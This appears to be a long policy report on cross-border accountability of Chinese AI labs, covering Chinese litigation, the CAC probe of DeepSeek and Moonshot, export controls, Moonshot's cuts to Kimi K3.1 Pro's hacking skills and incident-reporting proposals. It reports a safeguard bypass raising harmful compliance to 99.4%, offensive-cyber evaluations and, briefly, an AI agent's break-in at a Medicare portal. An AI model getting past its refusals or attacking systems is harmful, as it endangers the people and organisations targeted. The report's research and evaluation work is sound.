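A foreigner can sue a Chinese AI company in China. China's Civil Procedure Law gives foreigners the same rights in court as citizens, unless their own country restricts Chinese litigants, and a plaintiff can normally sue a company where it is based. The family in Porto could therefore sue a Hangzhou lab in Hangzhou, which would avoid slow service under the Hague Convention. They also wouldn't face the difficulty of getting a foreign judgment recognised in China, because a Chinese court can seize the lab's Chinese assets directly.

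But a Chinese court might apply Portuguese law to the family's suit, rather than the rules on fault that the Supreme People's Court has just explained. A 2010 Chinese statute on cases with foreign elements generally applies the law of the place where the wrong occurred, and Chinese courts can treat either the place of the conduct or the place of the harm as that place. The lab trained the model in China and the patient died in Portugal, so a judge could choose either country's law. For online violations of privacy or reputation, the statute applies the law of the country where the victim lives.

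Portuguese law might suit the family better. A 2024 EU directive treats software as a product, so a victim does not have to prove fault. However, the directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The Chinese judge would have to establish what Portuguese law required, and would apply Chinese law if that proved impossible. Chinese rules of evidence would apply in either case.

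Suing in China would be difficult in practice for the family. A foreigner who wants a lawyer in a Chinese court must hire a Chinese one, and the family would need translations and authenticated documents. They would also have to prove that the model caused the omission, not the hospital or the Portuguese software company. A film studio could afford such a case more easily than a family suing over one death.

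Someone suing in Portugal could also have trouble getting evidence from the lab. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids companies in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without the Chinese authorities' approval, so even a lab willing to send its logs to a Portuguese judge could break Chinese law by doing so. DeepSeek explained its practices to South Korea's privacy regulator in 2025, so the rule does not prevent all cooperation, but it gives a reluctant provider a lawful reason to refuse to hand over data.

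### The investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot

In September 2026, the CAC began investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had let sensitive Chinese data reach the American company Anthropic, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had published a 154-page report on 10 September accusing seven Chinese labs of passing their customers' questions to Claude and collecting the answers. Labs can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation.

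Anthropic said that Moonshot had forwarded users' requests to Claude without telling them, and some of those requests contained information about military sites, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026). This accusation alarmed the Chinese authorities. The CAC feared that military, police and company data had reached the United States in breach of Chinese data law. It sent officials to both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff to find out how serious the leak was, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026).

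Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, reports that the CAC summoned all seven labs but soon concentrated on these two. The CAC seems to have cared more about what was in the labs' questions than about how many there were. Jing Yang, one of the reporters who broke the story, wrote that it chose the two "due to the examples the report detailed". The number of exchanges cannot explain the choice, since Anthropic counted more than 151 million by Alibaba, about 23 million by Moonshot and 12.1 million by DeepSeek.

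The investigation began within 12 days of a report by a foreign competitor. The CAC could question the companies' staff in person, which European regulators cannot do in China without permission. Under the 2023 regulation, officials can also require a provider to explain the source, amount and labelling of its training data and how its algorithms work. Italy's privacy regulator had asked DeepSeek similar questions about training data. The CAC also licenses AI services for the Chinese market and can order products withdrawn without going to court first.

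The reports describe only a concern for Chinese data. None mentions an inquiry into harm to foreigners, although Moonshot and DeepSeek have users abroad whose questions may also have gone to Claude without their knowledge. The reports also do not suggest that the CAC was investigating the distillation itself, which was Anthropic's complaint.

On 8 September, American law enforcement and intelligence agencies said that Chinese companies' distillation might be happening with Beijing's knowledge. The investigation suggests that the CAC at least did not know what data was leaving, although a government can tolerate distillation and still object to losing military secrets. As of 22 September, the CAC had not decided on a penalty and neither company had commented publicly.

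Anthropic got a quick response, perhaps without intending to, because its evidence showed a danger to China. Foreign authorities could use the same approach. A Portuguese regulator, for example, might get further with the CAC by showing that a faulty model also endangers Chinese patients than by asking it to protect Portuguese ones.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Officials had been discussing such controls since June. The options ranged from registering basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*.

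China's export catalogue bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence for others. Companies can export everything else freely if they register the contract, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. AsiaOne reports that the draft AI list covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

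Under the exemption, the controls would not affect DeepSeek's R1 or other models that people have already downloaded, but they could affect new ones. If a lab needs even a simplified licence to publish weights that use a listed technology, the Ministry of Commerce can refuse the licence or attach conditions. Beijing would then have a formal way to stop a dangerous open-weight model before its release, after which no one can fully contain it.

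It is unclear whether China would use this power to protect foreigners. The ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse, but earlier consultations concerned keeping strategically important technology from moving overseas or coming under Western ownership, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). The two aims sometimes coincide. Officials might hold back a model that could break into South Korean banks because it could break into Chinese banks too. They would have much less reason to check whether a model omits drug doses from letters in Portuguese.

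The controls could put some services further out of Europe's reach. A Chinese company might need a licence to install a restricted model in a data centre in Frankfurt, but not to serve German customers from Hangzhou. If licences were slow or uncertain, companies would have a reason to keep their servers in China, where European officials can neither inspect nor seize them. The draft would also do nothing about incidents after release, because licences are decided in advance and the reported terms include no duty to warn foreign users or repair a model that has harmed them.

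### A death in Porto under Chinese law

Suppose a lab in Hangzhou offers a chatbot in China, sells access to the same model abroad, and publishes the weights. A hospital in Porto uses the model to write a discharge letter. The model leaves out the patient's reduced dose, and the patient dies. Nobody in China is harmed. The table shows what Chinese law would probably require of the lab, depending on how the hospital runs the model.

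| Step | Hospital uses the lab's servers | Hospital runs a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | No duty to look for harm abroad | No duty, and no logs |
| Report the death | No duty: the service was not for the Chinese public, and no network suffered damage | No duty |
| Contain the harm | No duty to suspend the foreign service | No duty |
| Investigate | Must answer Chinese regulators if they ask; needs approval to give stored data to Portuguese authorities | The same, though outsiders can test the hospital's copy |
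| Correct the model | Only if the fault also produces illegal content in the Chinese service | The same, and the hospital must install the corrected version itself |
| Compensate the family | Possibly, if the family sues | Possibly, but the lab may claim the protection for open-source developers |

The family's strongest right is therefore to compensation, the last and slowest of the six steps. For the other five, they would depend on the lab's goodwill or on Chinese officials intervening. Voluntary safety measures, such as Moonshot's limits on its models' hacking ability, matter partly because the law leaves these gaps.

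Foreign victims would be better protected if the lab leaked their data. Suppose it left the chat histories of 1.2 million European users open to anyone on the internet. China's Personal Information Protection Law covers personal data handled inside China, whatever the person's citizenship. The lab would have to fix the leak and notify the authorities, and it would also have to tell the users unless it had effectively prevented harm to them. If they sued under that law, the lab would have to prove it was not at fault. It might also have only four hours to report the leak to the CAC, but the reporting threshold refers to "citizens" and it is unclear whether Europeans count.

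## Moonshot's limits on hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, announced that it had deliberately made its newest model worse at hacking before publishing the weights, and presented this as its own choice. If a company that Western courts can hardly reach will limit its products because it shares others' worries about them, foreigners gain some protection without any legal power over it. But Moonshot also had commercial and political reasons to act, and the limits left most of the model's hacking ability intact.

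### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched the previous model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) describes awe among developers and alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington.

On 23 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment of how well K3 could hack (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and contains 41 recent weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each weakness into a working attack, and it gets credit for milestones such as crashing the program or gaining control of its memory. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets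 an attacker run any code on the target.

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24.4%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, while the American models averaged 20 successes in 41 tasks.

The second test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished it in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders and was built with a way through, so a well-run bank would be a much harder target. But UK AISI and CAISI concluded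 that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once someone had given it initial access.

The comparison may make K3 look less useful to hackers than it was. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A hacker choosing between public services might therefore have got more help from K3 than from a more capable American model. The results were also preliminary, because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the two bodies could run. A separate assessment, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found K3 substantially more reliable in long attacks than the open-weight models Irregular had tried before.

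K3's low scores are weak evidence that Moonshot was being careful. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap, and Anthropic later accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. A model trained partly on another model's answers would learn less about hacking if the other model refused hacking questions. Moonshot still published K3's weights after the assessment.

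### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, Beijing time. Constantin (2026) covered the launch in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* while it was still 23 October in Europe. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a version of K3 with much more reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks it attempts.

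As this training grew, Moonshot found that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting weaknesses, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

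To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the model with a version trained in the same way but with nothing removed. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) describes the company's internal test. Each task contains a real weakness in software such as the Linux kernel or the Exim mail server. The model receives the source code, the program and a short hint. It must then write an attack that runs code in an isolated environment and retrieves hidden text. It succeeds if any of three attempts works.

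| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

Without the removal of security material, the score would have risen by 57.2 points between K3 and K3.1 Pro. The removal reduced that rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot thinks general progress in programming and debugging automatically improves hacking, which would explain why the removal had so little effect. The 81% score is high for a model that anyone can download, but Moonshot chose the tasks and supplied hints, so it does not mean that K3.1 Pro can break into eight programs out of ten.

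### Whether anyone has tested the claim

Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face.

Four days later, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI, published a test of the model's refusals, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. They found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but that a simple bypass raised this to as much as 99.4%. They tested whether the model would help, not how much hacking skill it had lost. Their result makes that loss of skill more important, because if anyone can get past the refusals, a hacker is limited only by what the model is able to do.

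Outsiders can now measure K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, for example by running it on ExploitBench and comparing its score with K3's 32.2%. UK AISI said in its July 2026 trends report that it planned to test K3 once the weights were public, using the same cyber tasks and simulated networks it had used for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Running those tests on K3.1 Pro would show how far it still trails the closed models.

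Nobody can confirm the 9.5-point reduction without testing the unfiltered version, which Moonshot has not published and should not publish. Moonshot could let a government institute test that version privately.

A further test would be to train the public model on hacking material and record how much it costs to restore the lost skill. Antipov wrote in October that nobody knew this cost. American assessors spent an estimated $4,400 to remove most refusals from a Zhipu model. Teaching a skill is usually harder than removing a refusal, but K3.1 Pro has lost only a little of its hacking skill, so a competent criminal group might not need much money or data to restore it.

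### A limit that rises with the frontier

Moonshot said it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

The word "absolute" loosens this rule because Moonshot compares its model with the best available, including closed models. The rule therefore lets it publish the most dangerous open-weight model in the world. But a closed provider can close a hacker's account, as OpenAI did with the attacker in Zhuhai, while Moonshot can do nothing about a downloaded copy. The permitted level also rises whenever an American company releases a stronger model. In June, Zhipu co-founder Jie Tang predicted that China would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the end of the year, according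 to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Under Moonshot's rule, a lab with such a model could publish it once closed models had moved ahead.

Moonshot replies that open weights help organisations find weaknesses in their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review, and that such abilities should spread gradually. A delay has some value. If closed models find a weakness in Chrome first, Google can fix it and most users will get the update automatically before an open-weight model can exploit the same flaw. But three months would not help much if the hospital in Porto is still running a records system that its supplier no longer updates.

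It is hard to tell whether the rule forced Moonshot to reduce the model's hacking ability. It did if the unfiltered version, which scored 90.5%, was ahead of the closed models. If that version already trailed them, Moonshot went further than its rule required. Maier points out that outsiders cannot check the comparison between K3.1 Pro and closed models because Moonshot used its own benchmark.

### Why Moonshot may have done it

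The joint assessment may have influenced Moonshot. It appeared three months before the announcement and compared K3 with the world's leading models, as Moonshot's rule does. Moonshot may also have responded to the criticism of K3's safeguards, since K3.1 Pro refuses almost all direct requests for harmful help. However, the two sets of testers made different kinds of requests. The assessment was also fairly reassuring about K3, and Moonshot's own tests, which showed hacking ability rising sharply during training, seem more likely to have worried its staff. Correspondence between Moonshot and either government body could show whether the assessment mattered. So could the date when Moonshot began filtering the data, because the assessment cannot have prompted an earlier decision.

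Moonshot may also have limited the model's hacking ability to reassure foreign customers. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points at launch, behind only Opus 5.5 with 58. Moonshot has a reputation to protect if it is to sell a leading model at American prices, and Anthropic damaged that reputation in September by accusing it of secretly passing users' questions to Claude. But removing hacking data does not reassure customers who are worried about confidentiality, and some customers would prefer a model that is better at finding flaws. Evidence that large customers had asked for the limits would make this explanation much stronger.

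Fear of American sanctions is another possible motive. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November, found numerical patterns in K3's weights that match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States restricts from export to China. The patterns show how Moonshot created the weights but do not prove that it used the chips for training. American officials had already alleged that Moonshot was using them, and American agencies had complained in September about Chinese distillation. Weakening K3.1 Pro's hacking ability would address neither complaint, although it might make Moonshot look less threatening in general. Sanctions would be a convincing explanation only if Moonshot had faced a threat of them over hacking before it trained the model.

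China's draft export controls, which would restrict AI tools for writing malware and finding vulnerabilities, appeared on 16 October, eight days before the announcement. That was almost certainly too late to cause the decision, because Moonshot had to filter the data, train two versions of a very large model and compare them. But Chinese officials had been discussing controls since June, and ChinaTalk notes a Reuters report of 7 July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. Officials also questioned Moonshot's staff in September about the alleged data leak, so the company had good reason to consider what regulators wanted. Not every part of the state was wary of open release, and in July Beijing's city government celebrated K3 as the world's largest open-source model in Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's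 Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

If the expected controls were the main reason, other Chinese labs should soon start removing similar data, including labs with few foreign customers. If only the labs that sell abroad remove it, customers or foreign governments would be a better explanation.

Finally, Moonshot's staff may simply have been worried. The company published an unflattering figure, when it could have announced the removal and left out the 81%. But acting on the worry required little sacrifice. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Moonshot AI reports a score of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, just behind the 66.4% for Opus 5.5. Delaying or withholding a model that customers wanted would be much stronger evidence of concern.

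Moonshot's own measurements and pressure from Chinese regulators seem to explain the decision best. They fit the timing, and only the Chinese authorities had real power over the company. If this explanation is right, the case is only a partial example of a norm spreading without legal leverage, because Chinese regulators held the most relevant leverage.

### Promises and published tests across the Chinese industry

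Chinese companies had been making safety promises for some time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers from around the world signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define which dangerous abilities its models must not have without adequate protection, and to plan what to do if a model developed them. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory, and still was in January 2025, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit.

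In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed their own AI Safety Commitments. They promised to attack their own models to find serious risks, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up safety teams. Many of these promises resemble the Seoul ones and some of the wording is identical, so Singer sees good reason to believe that the Seoul document directly inspired the Chinese one. The Chinese text has a line on safety measures for open-source projects but puts less weight than the Seoul text on defining dangerous abilities in advance. Moonshot's rule about the frontier is closer in spirit to the Seoul commitments than the Chinese ones.

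The Chinese state was involved in the spread of this norm, although there appears to have been no foreign compulsion. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced the commitments, and an industry alliance that the ministry guides led the work. Recommendations from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 later formed the basis of binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a company might have signed because it expected regulation to follow.

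Zhipu's risk framework for open-weight models and its staged release of GLM-5.3 are consistent with the promise it made in Seoul, but one company's example is not enough to show that signing led to either.

Promises would be easier to judge if companies published their test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for such results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), relaying a Reuters story, gives the results:

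- 31 releases (3.6%) had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model.
- Nine of those (1.1% of all releases) had the result at or before launch.
- 813 releases had no safety disclosure at all.

That leaves 13 releases that presumably had some disclosure but no result for the particular model.

The percentages are correct, but they make the companies look worse than a narrower count might. The total averages about 95 releases per company, so it must include many minor models and variants, for which a separate safety report matters less than for K3. It also goes back to 2021, long before the companies made any commitments. A fairer test of the December commitments would count only major models released after the signing. The companies may also have run tests they did not publish, and the count includes no American companies for comparison. Even so, the companies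 published nine results at launch, an average of one each in almost six years. Moonshot's figures for K3.1 Pro came after the count closed.

### The Brussels effect

Foreign rules can also spread because companies find it easier to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to make different products for different countries. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect in her 2020 book of the same name. For example, the EU required new phones to use the USB-C socket, and Apple switched its new iPhones to it worldwide instead of making a separate European model.

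Bradford argues that this happens only under five conditions. The regulator must govern a large market, have the capacity to enforce its rules, and choose strict ones. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to consumers, who stay in Europe even if the company leaves. The company must also find it impractical to make separate versions for the strict market and everywhere else. Hosted and open-weight models meet different conditions.

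| Condition | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Met if the provider earns money from Europeans | Weak, because a free download earns nothing directly |
| Capacity to enforce | Partly met: the EU can fine a provider but may not be able to collect | Partly met: officials can test the model themselves but cannot recall copies |
| Strict rules | Met for models with systemic risk | Met for models with systemic risk; weaker models have exemptions |
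| Target that cannot move away | Met, because European customers stay where they are | Weak: a provider can exclude Europe in its licence and lose little |
| Impractical to make separate versions | Often not met, because the provider can change settings by country | Met, because anyone can download any version |

The EU has commercial leverage over a provider that earns revenue from a hosted model in Europe, but the provider can limit any improvement to European users. DeepSeek, for example, wrote a separate section of its privacy policy for Europeans. A safer open-weight model benefits everyone who uses it. If Moonshot published a version with less hacking ability for Europe and a more capable one for Brazil, Europeans could download the Brazilian version. But the EU has little commercial leverage over a lab that only gives its models away.

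Moonshot sells a hosted service and also publishes its weights, which makes it a better candidate for the Brussels effect than a lab that only publishes weights. The EU could threaten Moonshot's sales of the hosted service, and if Moonshot changed the underlying model in response, people who downloaded the weights would benefit too.

K3.1 Pro probably counts as a model with systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. Antipov reports that it uses about 104 billion parameters for each token. By the usual estimate, training such a model would pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. This classification would require Moonshot to assess and reduce serious risks, including cyberattacks. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to do so.

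So the EU may have had some influence on the October decision. But the reasons AsiaOne and Maier report from Moonshot's announcement concern the spread of hacking ability, and neither source mentions the AI Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories to the EU's Code of Practice. The Brussels effect would be more plausible if Moonshot signed the Code or described its tests in the Code's terms.

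### Safer releases and incident reports

In its announcement, Moonshot addressed what to release but did not promise to tell anyone if a hacker used K3.1 Pro in an attack. A company can easily follow a norm about what to release without following one about reporting attacks.

A company can limit a model before release with one decision and advertise it, whereas reporting incidents means repeatedly admitting failures, sometimes to regulators who may fine it or victims who may sue. Outsiders can also test a released model, but they may never learn that a provider kept quiet about an attack. Safer releases are therefore likely to spread faster than incident reporting when both depend on persuasion and reputation.

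Moonshot's conduct fits this pattern. In October it published detailed figures on what its model could do, but in September it made no public comment for at least 12 days after Anthropic's accusation. It may have had legal reasons to stay quiet during an investigation, but users whose questions had gone abroad would have needed the information then.

Outsiders have revealed most of what the public knows about incidents involving Chinese models, which fits Kang Lee's complaint that the developers do not report criminal use. But DeepSeek's answers to South Korea's privacy regulator suggest that a Chinese lab will discuss its failures when an authority asks specific questions and the lab wants to stay in that country's market.

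A Chinese lab could start by publishing a summary of misuse, which is less risky than a full incident report. Moonshot has the logs of its hosted service, so it could report how many accounts it closed for hacking, what the users had tried to do and whether it warned the targets. The summary would not cover downloaded copies, but security teams could use its descriptions of attempted attacks to recognise similar ones from any model.

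## Proposals for international incident reporting

A lab that publishes a summary of misuse can decide what to include and when to publish. Governments and international organisations have proposed ways to make incident reporting more regular and to share reports across borders. By December 2026, they had produced a shared format for reports, several declarations, and an agreement between the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents, but none of these required providers to report anything.

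### The OECD's format and the G7's questionnaire

The OECD published its common reporting framework in February 2025. Its 29 criteria set out what a report should contain, and Perset and colleagues intended them as a global benchmark. Each country would still decide under its own laws who has to report, to whom and after what kind of incident. If Portugal and Japan both used the format, their officials could more easily check whether one model had caused similar harm in both countries. But if a country adopts the format without legally requiring reports, providers can decline to submit them, and the country may receive few.

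China is not an OECD member, but the format has support there. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, recommends drawing on it. The report's contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. A shared format may be the easiest thing for China and Western countries to agree on, because using it does not commit anyone to reporting incidents.

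The OECD also runs an online monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which collects cases automatically from news reports. It can record an incident even when the provider stays silent, but a journalist has to find the story first. In Porto, the two letters that the pharmacist corrected would probably never make the news, and a newspaper might report the death as an ordinary medical error. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), the monitor shows a sharper rise in reports since January 2025, and the separate AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Greater press interest in AI may explain part of the rise.

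The G7's reporting framework, which the OECD runs, covers companies' general safety practices. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Companies publish answers to a standard questionnaire about how they look for risks, test their models and handle incidents. By September 2025, the OECD had analysed answers from 20 organisations. Companies can describe their incident procedures without disclosing any incidents. Participation is voluntary, and China is not a G7 member.

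### The Finnish–Norwegian call and the Manchester Compact

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway issued a statement calling for stronger international control of the most advanced AI models (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Leaders and ministers from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission also signed it. Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 signatory countries, not including the United States or China. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was among the first to sign, two days before he told the public about OpenAI's break-in at the Medicare portal.

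The signatories want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, but they do not define such an incident or say who must report it. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such a body could act on a powerful new model before it hurt anyone, but it might have no reason to meet if a model below the threshold caused a death in a hospital.

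The statement is not binding, and the American government opposes this kind of international regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, promised to keep seeking an agreement anyway and said talks were under way in the G7 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). On 9 November, governments, researchers and large AI companies meeting in Paris pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*). This pledge goes a little further than the September call because companies themselves promised to share warnings, but it is voluntary.

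Britain wants to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced the plan on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so Britain could put the proposal directly to the two countries that missed the Finnish–Norwegian call. By early December, Britain had announced only the topics, and governments had yet to settle who would disclose an incident, to whom, how quickly, and what would happen if a company refused. Britain had also agreed with Norway on 12 November to work more closely on AI security and international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

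### China's new organisation and the UN's panel

China has promoted an international body of its own. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include making AI development beneficial, safe and fair. The chair of a high-level meeting held there that month called for technical monitoring, early warning of risks, emergency response and "necessary" international mechanisms for managing crises. The World Internet Conference's account of both events does not mention any requirement for companies or governments to report incidents to the new organisation.

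The chair's statement and the Finnish–Norwegian call overlap more than their separate lists of supporters suggest, since both call for warnings to be shared across borders. Supporters are more likely to disagree about who should run the system and whether outsiders may check a government's answers. A Chinese lab would find it harder to ignore a request from an organisation that its own government had founded, but the organisation might be reluctant to embarrass that government.

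The UN offers a forum that includes both China and the West. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence about AI in general, and the dialogue lets governments discuss policy. Neither gives a hospital a way to report a faulty model or get an answer from its provider.

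### The alert channel between the United States and China

The United States and China, which develop the most capable models, have agreed to warn each other directly about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026, while keeping American controls on chip exports out of the talks. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to it within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they also established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due in November.

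The White House and China's State Council announced the channel in almost identical terms, except that the Americans called AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. A hotline lets leaders talk quickly in an emergency, but an incident channel also needs people to collect reports, decide which are serious and check them before passing them on.

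Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said each side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. A week later, public statements had still not made clear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

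Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the sidelines of a Pacific summit. On 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement covers the use of weapons and would not help anyone report a civilian incident.

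One advantage of the channel over the other proposals is that each government can compel the companies at home. China's internet regulator questioned DeepSeek's and Moonshot's staff in person within days of Anthropic's accusations. But a government can only warn about incidents it knows of, and a company may not promptly tell even its own government. The channel also excludes third countries. If an American agent broke into another Australian website, Washington would have no duty under this agreement to tell Canberra.

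The table compares the proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Binding? | Does China take part? | If the provider is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD common framework | Each country decides | Each country decides | No | Not a member | Depends on national law |
| OECD incident monitor | Nobody has to report; it collects news stories | News coverage | No | Not a member | It can still record what journalists find |
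| G7 reporting framework | Companies publish answers through the OECD | None; it covers general practices | No | Not a member | The company's answers are missing |
| Finnish–Norwegian call | Governments would share reports | "Serious safety incidents", undefined | No | No | No procedure |
| Manchester Compact | To be negotiated | To be negotiated | To be negotiated | Could, as a G20 member | To be negotiated |
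| World AI Cooperation Organization | No reporting duty described | None described | Members signed an agreement, but it has no known reporting duty | Yes | No procedure described |
| UN panel and dialogue | No incident reports | None | No | Yes, as a UN member | No procedure |
| US–China channel | Each government warns the other | Serious incidents; no published threshold | A political agreement | Yes | The home government could question the provider |

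### Deciding which incidents need an international response

An international body could not investigate every wrong answer from a chatbot, so it would need a way to pick out the incidents that matter to several countries. Gomez and colleagues designed one from existing AI laws and from rules in fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety. An official works through eight criteria in order:

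1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does the law exclude this kind of case, for example because it is military?
3. Did the model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the official assesses them together.
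5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it at least "severe", the fourth of five levels?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Would permanent damage in one country also affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a fault in other systems or countries?

The official then discards the case, issues an alert so that others can prepare, or escalates the case so that the response can be coordinated internationally. Severe harm that spreads across borders leads to escalation, while a revealing near miss usually leads to an alert.

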